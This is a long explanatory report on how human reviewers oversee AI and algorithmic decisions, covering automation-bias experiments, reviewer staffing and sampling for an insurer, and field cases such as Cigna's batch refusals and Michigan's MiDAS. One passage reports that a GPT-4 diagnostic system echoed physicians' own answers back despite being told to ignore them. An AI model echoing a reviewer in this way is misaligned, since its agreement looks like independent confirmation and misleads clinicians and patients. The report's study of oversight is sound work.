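A reviewer can't anchor on a suggestion they haven't seen yet. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, tried to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

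Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. They decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

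They also seem to have had a cost. Across all questions, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The effect of a forcing design therefore depends on how often the advice is wrong:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × 19 points) − (share right × 5 points)

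If these figures applied to the insurer, forcing would raise reviewers' accuracy on suggested refusals by about 3 points, because a third of those suggestions are wrong. If reviewers had to check all 1,000 suggestions, of which 5.5% are wrong, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The figures come from pictures of meals, so the numbers won't carry over to insurance files, but the direction of the effects probably will. Forcing makes most sense where errors are common, or where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

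*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians. One group saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group diagnosed each case first, then saw the AI's view and could revise their answers. Both groups could see a comparison of the two views.

The physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's view before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterward, a difference that could be chance. The second group had scored 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the first group scored 8.9 points higher. In the second group, these scores rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's view and fell in 12 (about 8%).

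The trial can't show whether deciding before or after seeing the AI's suggestion is better for catching a wrong one. The researchers did not plant any errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial does show what a deployer may lose by delaying good suggestions.

It also revealed an unexpected problem in the second group, where physicians pasted their own answers into the system before it gave its opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI went second, but only 3% of the time when it went first. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers. A reviewer may mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. The insurer should therefore generate the suggestion before the review and keep the reviewer's first answer away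 from the model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgements before sharing either, but does not test this.

Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. For an insurer with 81 suggested refusals a day, an extra 92 seconds each adds about two hours of daily work.

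Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated reviewer with a long queue can easily get around the decide-first design by entering "refuse" every time and then reading the software's suggestion.

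Even so, I would use it for suggested refusals. The reviewer records whether the request meets the rule, fails it or is unclear before seeing the suggestion. The software then saves an insurer little time on refusals, because a clinician still has to reach an independent view, so the saving has to come from the approvals.

### Asking for reasons

In many systems, reviewers have to explain an override but can accept a suggestion with one click. This makes agreeing easier. In the emissions experiment, a similar extra step led workers to miss more errors.

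The simplest remedy is to require the same effort for both. Matschak and colleagues recommend making users justify changing their own answer to the AI's, but did not test this. Reviewers will soon fill a free-text box with sentences copied from the last case, such as "does not meet criteria". A better option is to ask for a fact, such as which rule the request fails and which documents the reviewer searched. At 30 seconds each, 81 answers a day take about 40 minutes.

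Reminding reviewers that they are responsible seems to achieve less. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu gave ten written cases to 96 physicians in China, who diagnosed each case before seeing ChatGPT's advice. Physicians told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for those given no such statement. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, though that drop could be due to chance. Their confidence was also a much worse guide to whether they were right. Vendors may protect themselves with terms that make the clinician responsible for every output, but this result gives little reason to think such terms make patients safer.

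A fourth group saw a reminder about responsibility only when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and they were right 71.7% of the time. Their first answers were no better than the other groups', so the gain came from better decisions about when to change them. Much of it may have come from accepting good advice, since the study doesn't give separate results for wrong advice. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminder if they see it often. In this design, a physician who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case, so nobody rechecked a mistake that both had made.

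Financial incentives have a larger effect, but they aren't sufficient. In the experiment Shimabukuro describes, incentives and feedback raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overrode from 20% to 42%. People were still 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. An insurer that wants to try incentives should pay for correct decisions on cases with known answers, because paying for overrides would only produce more overrides.

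The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Effect when the advice was wrong | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | Score 7.6 points higher over six cases, half with errors | Three more models for each case |
| Stating that 20% of advice is wrong | Errors in 13% of cases, against 29% with no figure | None seen |
| General warning | Fewer errors in one experiment, no clear effect in the next | None seen |
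| Decide first, wait or click to see | Followed 48% of wrong advice, against 64% | About 5 points less accurate with right advice |
| AI's view second instead of first | Not tested | 57 to 92 seconds more per case, and lower scores on key decisions |
| Showing what influenced a price estimate | No clear reduction | People who felt they understood the AI followed more wrong advice |
| Statement of full responsibility | Not reported separately, no gain in overall accuracy | None seen |
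| Reminder on disagreement | Not reported separately, overall accuracy 12.5 points higher | May wear off |
| Incentives and feedback | Overrode 42% of wrong answers, against 20% | Cost of the rewards |

Nobody has shown that these effects add up. A deployer that combines a warning, a traffic light and a decide-first screen may get less than the sum of their separate effects, and its reviews will be slower.

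### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose the insurer's software makes 600 suggestions a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all takes 60 hours of work a day. A reviewer who works an eight-hour day might spend six hours on files, after breaks, meetings and calls to doctors, so the insurer needs ten reviewers. Two reviewers would have 12 hours between them, or 72 seconds a case.

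In 72 seconds a clinician can read the suggestion and perhaps a summary, but can't review a forty-page file, even with a warning or traffic-light indicator. Before signing the contract, a deployer should do this calculation using the time its own staff take to read real files carefully. If they take ten minutes per file instead of six, it needs 17 reviewers.

Review can cost more than the software. At $100 an hour, six minutes of a clinician's time costs $10, four times the $2.50 per decision that the deployer in the earlier example paid for its software. A business case that counts only the software fee leaves out most of the cost.

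The average also doesn't show the days when there are too few reviewers. If two of the ten are away, the other eight can handle 480 cases, leaving 120. After a week of this the backlog is 600, a full day's work, and managers will be tempted to ask everyone to speed up. The deployer should decide in advance how to respond to a shortage. It can bring in trained staff from elsewhere or stop taking suggestions from the software for some types of request. It shouldn't let the minutes per case fall without a deliberate decision.

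### Reviewing everything or only some cases

The insurer can reduce the reviewers' work by having them check only suggested refusals. At the rates in the running example, 600 suggestions include 81 refusals, of which 27 are wrong, and 519 approvals, of which six are wrong. Reviewing the refusals takes 8.1 hours, so two reviewers have enough time to do it and could spend almost nine minutes on each file.

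| Cases reviewed | Hours a day at six minutes | Reviewers needed | Wrong suggestions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 60 | 10 | None |
| The 81 suggested refusals | 8.1 | 2 | 6 wrong approvals |

This is usually a good trade for an insurer, because the eight extra reviewers would be looking for six wrong approvals. It is a worse trade when a wrong approval can hurt the person, as with unnecessary surgery or an unaffordable loan.

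Reviewing only the cases in which the software is unsure is more dangerous. Suppose the software gives 61 of the 81 suggested refusals a confidence score of at least 95% and the other 20 a lower one. If the scores were well calibrated, at most about three of the 61 would be wrong. But if the software is overconfident, 15 of the 61 might be wrong, along with 12 of the 20. Reviewers who see only the 20 uncertain cases can't catch the 15 errors among the others.

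The insurer's records would not show this. If the reviewers correct ten of the 12 errors they see, the insurer will calculate a detection rate of 83%. The reviewers will also have overturned half of the suggestions they saw, which looks like vigilant checking. The true detection rate is ten out of all 27 errors, or 37%.

The errors that confidence routing hides are also likely to be repeated, since software that misreads a coverage rule may give every similar case the same high score. Patients refused because of that misreading would not get the careful human review that a low-scoring request receives, such as one that falls between two rules.

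Confidence scores can still help the insurer decide how to review a refusal, as long as every refusal is reviewed regardless of its score. The insurer could give uncertain cases more time or a more senior clinician. It could also withhold the suggestion when the score is low, so that it doesn't influence the reviewer. *From model failure to system harm* cites research in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias. Reviewers need to know that a missing suggestion is deliberate, or they may take it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

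The number of reviewers should depend more on the consequences of an error than on the software's confidence. A suggestion to refuse a transplant should get two reviewers even if the software scores it at 99%, while one may be enough for a suggestion to refuse a brand of cream. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, two catch 75%. The second reviewer must not see the first one's answer, because the insurer would then be paying for two reviews but getting little more than one opinion.

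Where the law allows a deployer to leave some cases unreviewed, it should still review a random sample of them. If the insurer in the example insisted on confidence routing, reviewing ten of the 61 confident refusals each day would take one hour. With a quarter of those refusals wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be about 6% on the first day and 0.3% over two days. Rarer errors take longer to find. At ten cases a day, the insurer would need 30 working days to collect the 300 error-free cases that support an error rate below about 1%. Reviewers should decide the sampled cases without seeing the suggestion, and the insurer can add test cases with known errors to check whether they are paying attention.

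### Escalation

A reviewer who can choose only "accept" or "override" will sometimes have to guess. The screen needs a third button for cases that are unclear, need a specialist or lack a document. Without it, a tired reviewer who isn't sure will probably accept the software's suggestion because it is at least an answer.

The insurer must give specialists time to handle these cases. If reviewers escalate one in ten of the 81 suggested refusals and each takes a specialist 20 minutes, the insurer needs nearly three hours of specialists' time a day. Without that time, the escalated cases will sit in a second queue until a deadline forces a decision, and reviewers will learn to stop escalating. The insurer also needs a rule for a case that reaches its deadline undecided. Asking the doctor for the missing note, or approving the request, is fairer to the patient than letting the suggested refusal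 take effect.

Individual cases can also reveal a fault in the system. If three reviewers notice in one week that the software has ignored translated physiotherapy notes, correcting their own three files will not help the patients whose files went to other reviewers. Reviewers need a way to report the pattern, and a named person needs the authority to stop suggestions of that type the same day. That person shouldn't be the manager whose budget depends on the number of files closed. The insurer should then review earlier refusals of the same kind.

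### Keeping a record of what the reviewer saw

A log that contains only the final decision and the reviewer's name can't show whether anyone reviewed the case. For each suggestion, the deployer should keep:

- the suggestion, score, explanation and any warning, exactly as they appeared on the screen
- the versions of the model and of the vendor's instructions to it
- the documents available, and which of them the reviewer opened
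- the reviewer's first answer, final answer and reasons, with the time of each
- any escalation, and what happened to it

The insurer has to save the text itself, because it may not be able to recreate it. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses for the same case, and a vendor may have replaced the model by the time a patient appeals. If the patient's lawyer asks in November why a clinician refused a scan in March, the insurer can't answer by running the file through the software again.

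The first answer is easy to leave out, but the insurer needs it to find cases in which a clinician was right alone and then switched to the software's wrong answer. Otherwise, those cases look the same as ones in which the clinician agreed with the software from the start.

Timing data can mislead, because a file may stay open while the reviewer is away, and a reviewer who knows that the insurer counts minutes can leave files open deliberately. The documents opened and the facts cited in the reviewer's reasons are better evidence. The insurer should also tell reviewers what it records and why. If they believe that the log exists mainly to blame them, they have a reason to agree with the software, because a clinician who accepted a wrong suggestion can blame the system, while one who overrode a correct suggestion has to explain the mistake alone.

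## How human review has worked in deployed systems

Deployers rarely publish their review logs, so the public learns how review works mainly from leaked documents, lawsuits and government re-examinations. A few researchers have also had access to an organisation's data. In four well-documented cases, people reviewed the software's output before a decision was made but left many or most of its mistakes uncorrected. In two others, staff working with software did well.

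### Cigna's batch refusals

The American health insurer Cigna built a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, more than a decade ago. It lists the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for refusal and a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs, signs the refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

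In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director refused 121,000 of them. The directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

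Cigna denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It said it had created the system, PXDX, to pay routine claims faster, and that no patient went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment, however. PXDX is much simpler than most AI, but a deployer could use the same signing process with any software.

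Costs help to explain why the review was so quick. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, reviewing each claim properly would have cost more than refusing it saved, so the refusals made financial sense only if reviewers spent little time on them. Buyers can do the same calculation for a system they are considering. If the business case depends on reviewers spending only a few seconds per file, the review will probably be nominal.

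Nobody has published the share of these refusals that were wrong. A member of Congress cited a reversal rate of about 80% in a letter to Cigna, but that figure was for prior authorizations, according to ProPublica's report on the letter. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. Two Cigna members have sued the company in California, arguing that state rules require a thorough and fair review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist.

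One patient who did appeal, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The software decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, and the agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

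| Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Many accounts, including a University of Michigan explainer (2024), give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the re-examination, which covered about 22,000 findings made by the software alone (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure is better because it covers the whole group.

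The error rate was about half as high in cases with an investigator, but the investigators may not account for all of that difference. The agency did not refer cases to them at random, so those cases may already have been different. The investigated cases also included contact with the person accused, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Asking people for their side of the story may have prevented more errors than the investigators' judgement did. The agency still reversed nearly half of the findings in cases with an investigator.

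Partway through the re-examination, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged the person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make people appear to have worked while claiming benefits. For example, someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would appear to have earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks.

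The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. All other reasons combined account for reversals in only about 13% of the re-examined cases. Until the department disallowed the practice, an investigator who checked the software's arithmetic would have found it correct, because the mistake was in the agency's method. Even a careful reviewer can't be expected to catch the software's errors when required to apply the same wrong rule.

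The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered to the accused because the law set penalties of 400% for fraud. The state began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017 and later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Appeals had not solved the problem. People had resolved 4,955 fraud findings from the period by appealing, only about 7% of the total.

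### Poland's job centres

In 2014 Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a category from 24 pieces of information, and the clerk could accept or change the category. About two thirds of people were in the second category, which received most of the help. Roughly 30% were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and local offices had little to offer them.

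Clerks changed the category the software had assigned in just under 1% of cases, according to early statistics in Jędrzej Niklas's article *Poland* for AlgorithmWatch. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

In a government evaluation, 44% of Polish job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The clerks had not simply come to trust the software, and a warning about its mistakes would have told them little they did not already suspect. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, also criticises research on oversight for concentrating on people's cognitive limits. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional practice and the technology all shaped what the staff could do.

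Clerks also had some influence that the low override rate did not capture. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that staff influenced the result by choosing which answers to enter. The questionnaire had no way to record homelessness as an obstacle to work, so one clerk entered "too much competition" for people whom employers turned down for lack of an address. Another way to handle such cases was to make sure the person ended up in the third category whatever the software calculated.

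Some of these choices may have helped people, but others plainly deprived them of support. None would count as an override if the clerk then accepted the category, so a deployer that measured only overrides would think its staff had almost no effect. The unemployed person could not see which answers the clerk had ticked and had no administrative appeal.

Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. But the government abolished it after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not ministers, should have decided which data the system used. No official body seems to have worked out how many of the assigned categories were wrong, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors the clerks caught.

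### Arrests on a face recognition match

Many American police departments tell officers to treat a face recognition match as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. Under these policies, the software only suggests a match, and an officer must review it. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined detailed records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

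Those 23 departments are not a random sample. The Post identified 75 departments that used the technology, but only 40 shared records, and 17 of those had recorded too little to judge. Officers who make an arrest without corroboration may also still have the right person. The finding is therefore good evidence that officers often ignore the rule, but weak evidence of how often innocent people are harmed as a result.

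Christopher Gatlin's case shows that a review can take place without testing the match. A detective near St. Louis searched a database of arrest photographs using a blurry image of an attacker whose face was partly covered. Local policy was that results should not be the sole basis for any decision. Officers showed a set of photographs, including Gatlin's, to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first discarded Gatlin's picture, then chose it after an officer prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

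The victim's choice depended on the software's match, so it was not independent evidence. Face recognition software picks out the people in a database who most resemble the suspect, so a witness or an officer who compares the faces will see a likeness whether or not the match is right. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, which campaigns against police use of the technology, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups tainted in this way. A useful check needs information that the software did not have. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, police failed to check alibis in six of the eight wrongful arrests the Post confirmed, and failed to collect key evidence in five.

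One of the eight wrongful arrests would have happened even with perfect software. The facial recognition software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in footage from a Miami bank, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque, and checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

Yu and Wessler count 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have arrested because of a false facial recognition match. Three of these arrests took place between April and August 2025, long after the first cases became widely known. One of the three, Trevis Williams in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Since nobody knows how many searches police run, or how many people they wrongly arrest without the technology, the list cannot be used to calculate an error rate. But these cases make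 it hard to argue that a written warning is enough.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home or reported again. Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases with the highest risk of removal.

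The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared staff's decisions with both the original and recalculated versions. The fault gave them a rare chance to study how staff respond to wrong scores, because an ethics board would probably not let researchers plant such errors in real child abuse cases.

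Staff were often right to ignore a score that was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had placed in the top group by mistake, which is only somewhat lower than the 66% they investigated among all cases in that group.

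"Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from the one the tool would have given with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study doesn't show whether staff noticed bad predictions of that kind.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did as well as they did. Staff had heard the call, which the tool's score did not take into account. They could look up the family's records directly, where the information was still correct, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also displayed only a score, whereas a summary of the family's history might have made things worse by repeating the wrong data in a convincing form. The study could not test these explanations separately. It also leaves open whether people hired after 2016, who have always worked with a score, would be as willing to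 disagree with one.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together on real cases comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

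*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's main result, which concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, which *Augmentation or erosion?* takes from an earlier report on the trial.

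| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. It narrowly did so, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was a rate 18% higher.

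Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, meaning cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how much the extra detection benefited patients. It also tested one AI system in one national programme.

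The trial also doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, because both arrangements included them and no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. It supports replacing some second readers with AI, but it doesn't show that human review catches the AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small laboratory test in which ten British screen readers did much worse with AI than without it on cancers that the AI had missed. An arrangement can find more cancers overall and still make people worse at spotting the ones the software misses.

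### What the better settings had

The table compares the six cases. The last column mixes very different measures, so it can't rank them.

| Case | What the reviewer could check against | Pressure to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | The patient's file, which stayed closed | Monthly scorecards on speed | 1.2 seconds a case, errors unknown |
| MiDAS, with staff | Wage records and contact with the claimant | The agency used the same faulty method | 44% of findings reversed |
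| Polish job centres | An interview | Little time, and fear of supervisors | Under 1% of categories changed |
| Face recognition | Alibis and physical evidence, often not sought | A case to solve | 15 of 23 departments made arrests without corroboration |
| Allegheny County | The call and the family's full records | Supervisor's approval to reject a top score | 43% of wrong top flags rejected, against 34% of all |
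| MASAI | The mammogram itself | None reported | More cancers found with fewer readings |

Access to other information explains much of the difference between these cases. Allegheny's staff could contradict the tool because they had information it lacked, while police officers who compared two photographs were mostly repeating the software's own test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish radiologists worked from the same images as the AI. They had years of training in reading those images and could judge for themselves whether an area the AI marked was suspicious.

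The better settings also made disagreement a normal part of the job. Allegheny's staff rejected a third of the tool's most serious flags, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. That requirement evidently discouraged people less than the fear of reprisal did in Poland. The county could also investigate only a limited number of cases, and staff investigated about 45% of them both before and after the tool arrived. Accepting a doubtful flag therefore took time away from another child, whereas accepting a doubtful refusal at Cigna saved the company money.

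As in the experiments, having enough time did not guarantee a good review. Eight months passed between the attack in St. Louis and the line-up that led to Gatlin's arrest.

Allegheny is probably the closest comparison for the insurer in the running example. The insurer's clinicians can read the patient's records and call the treating doctor, so they can find information that the software missed or misread. They will lose that advantage if the insurer gives them only a summary, or if they apply the same mistaken coverage rule as the software.

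### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Allegheny's staff and Sweden's radiologists could do the work without software. Reviewers who use AI every day might gradually lose that ability, which would weaken their review even if the rules stayed the same.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

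If the AI caused that fall, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the figure could be as low as one in 62. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods without a similar group of doctors who never used AI, so something else, such as the season or the mix of patients, could explain the difference. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss is lasting. Even a real fall might not mean the doctors had lost skill. They may have searched less thoroughly because they had grown used to AI help, in which case their ability could return quickly.

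The possible loss has to be weighed against the benefit of using AI. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. A hospital that always has the AI available may reasonably accept somewhat weaker performance without it. Human review is different, because its purpose is to catch the AI's errors. If an insurer's clinicians can no longer judge a request unaided, the insurer can't rely on them to catch those errors or to take over if it suspends the software.

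The evidence is too limited to predict how fast this might happen to people who review insurance files. Still, having reviewers decide some cases each week without an AI suggestion takes little effort, and the results would give early warning of a decline.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Poor human review usually comes to light because something has gone badly wrong, for example when a former employee leaks a spreadsheet or a wrongly jailed person finds a determined lawyer. Offices where clerks correct the software's errors rarely attract investigations, and an office that approves everything may also escape notice if the people it harms don't complain. Four notorious failures are therefore weak evidence of how many deployers review outputs in name only.

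The successful cases are also a selected sample. Allegheny County let researchers study its technical fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that few organisations are so open. A county that allows this may also train and supervise its staff better than most. MASAI was a trial, and researchers were monitoring its results.

None of these cases compares similar decisions made with and without a reviewer. Even MASAI, the only randomised trial, had radiologists in both groups. Michigan comes closest, but its two groups differed in more than the presence of staff. Field cases are much better than experiments at showing how review fails. An experiment with ten vignettes would not have revealed that Polish clerks adjusted the answers instead of the result, or that Michigan's investigators used the same faulty method as the software. Field cases also show that an organisation can go years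 ignoring a rule that requires review, which an experiment can't show if it makes every participant complete the task.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that these policies assume, despite the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. According to Green, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer objections that a system is too inaccurate or too harsh by promising that a person will check its output. They also shift blame for errors from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the front-line worker who was supposed to correct it.

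After Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused people of fraud, a new state law required human verification of fraud findings, the Associated Press reported. But staff had already been involved in some of the earlier findings, and the agency had to reverse 44% of those, mostly because of the way it averaged wages. Correcting that method would have prevented many more false accusations than adding an investigator who followed it.

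Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a trained state examiner picked him out of hundreds of possible face recognition matches. The state police later said that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads. The examiner could therefore expect the detectives to catch a mistake, while the detectives could rely on the examiner's check.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case and approve or reject it.

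Review can serve purposes other than accuracy. People can question a named official about a decision in a way that they can't question software. When Gatlin's lawyer asked in court whether the detective's method was a reliable way to identify someone, the detective said it was not. People may also reasonably want another person to consider their circumstances before taking away their income, even if that person makes as many mistakes as a machine. An appeal also needs someone with the authority to change the result.

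These purposes still require a real review. Van Terheyden's refusal letter carried a doctor's name, but a doctor who signs in a second shows the patient no respect, and nobody can then explain the decision. The signature may even do harm by making the refusal look like a medical opinion. The argument from dignity supports having a reviewer who reads the file and is willing to hear from the person, which most nominal reviews don't offer.

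The most practical argument for keeping human reviewers is that removing them may leave no check at all. An agency short of money may fully automate a flawed system rather than abandon it. Michigan fully automated most of the cases it later re-examined, and the 85% reversal rate shows the risk. The corrections in Allegheny County, though modest, were still worthwhile for the families concerned.

This reply is a reason to keep reviewers in existing systems, but not to adopt a new system because of a review that nobody has tested. Green is persuasive on that point. Michigan could have checked a few hundred of the software's findings against employers' weekly wage records before accusing anyone. Employers were often slow to supply those records when the agency later asked for them, but even a partial set would probably have revealed the problem with averaging.

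## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Ordinary records would do little to help an insurer prove, as Green demands, that its human review works. They show that a clinician signed each refusal, when it was signed, and how often clinicians disagreed with the software, but not whether the clinicians caught the software's wrong suggestions.

### What signatures and override rates leave out

Auditors face this problem when they assess managers' reviews of company accounts. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American listed companies, warns that a sign-off by itself provides "little or no evidence" that a review is effective. Auditors also cannot conclude that a review works because they found no errors in the accounts. They have to test it directly, for example by repeating the review on selected items and comparing their findings with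 the manager's.

Mondaq applies the auditors' approach to AI and separates three things called a "control". The stated control is the rule, such as "a clinician reviews every refusal". The operating control is whatever makes the rule work in practice, including the clinician's time, access to the file and freedom to disagree. The evidence of operation is the record that this happened in a particular case. Cigna had signatures for its batch refusals, but according to the reporting its doctors never opened the files. A log of every document a clinician opened would have exposed that, but it couldn't show whether the clinician noticed a physiotherapy note on page 40.

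Override rates are hard to interpret. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cites an audit of a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* treats an override rate below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but notes that a very accurate system would produce the same figure.

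*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing, but a more plausible override rate proves little about whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose the system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. One team overturns 200 of the wrong suggestions and 95 of the right ones. Another team overturns 295 suggestions at random. Both have an override rate of 2.95%, but the first leaves 395 wrong decisions and the second about 766.

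### How many errors remain after review

The share of decisions that are wrong after review depends on the system's error rate (e), the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct (the detection rate, d), and the share of right suggestions that they change to wrong ones (f).

share of decisions wrong after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

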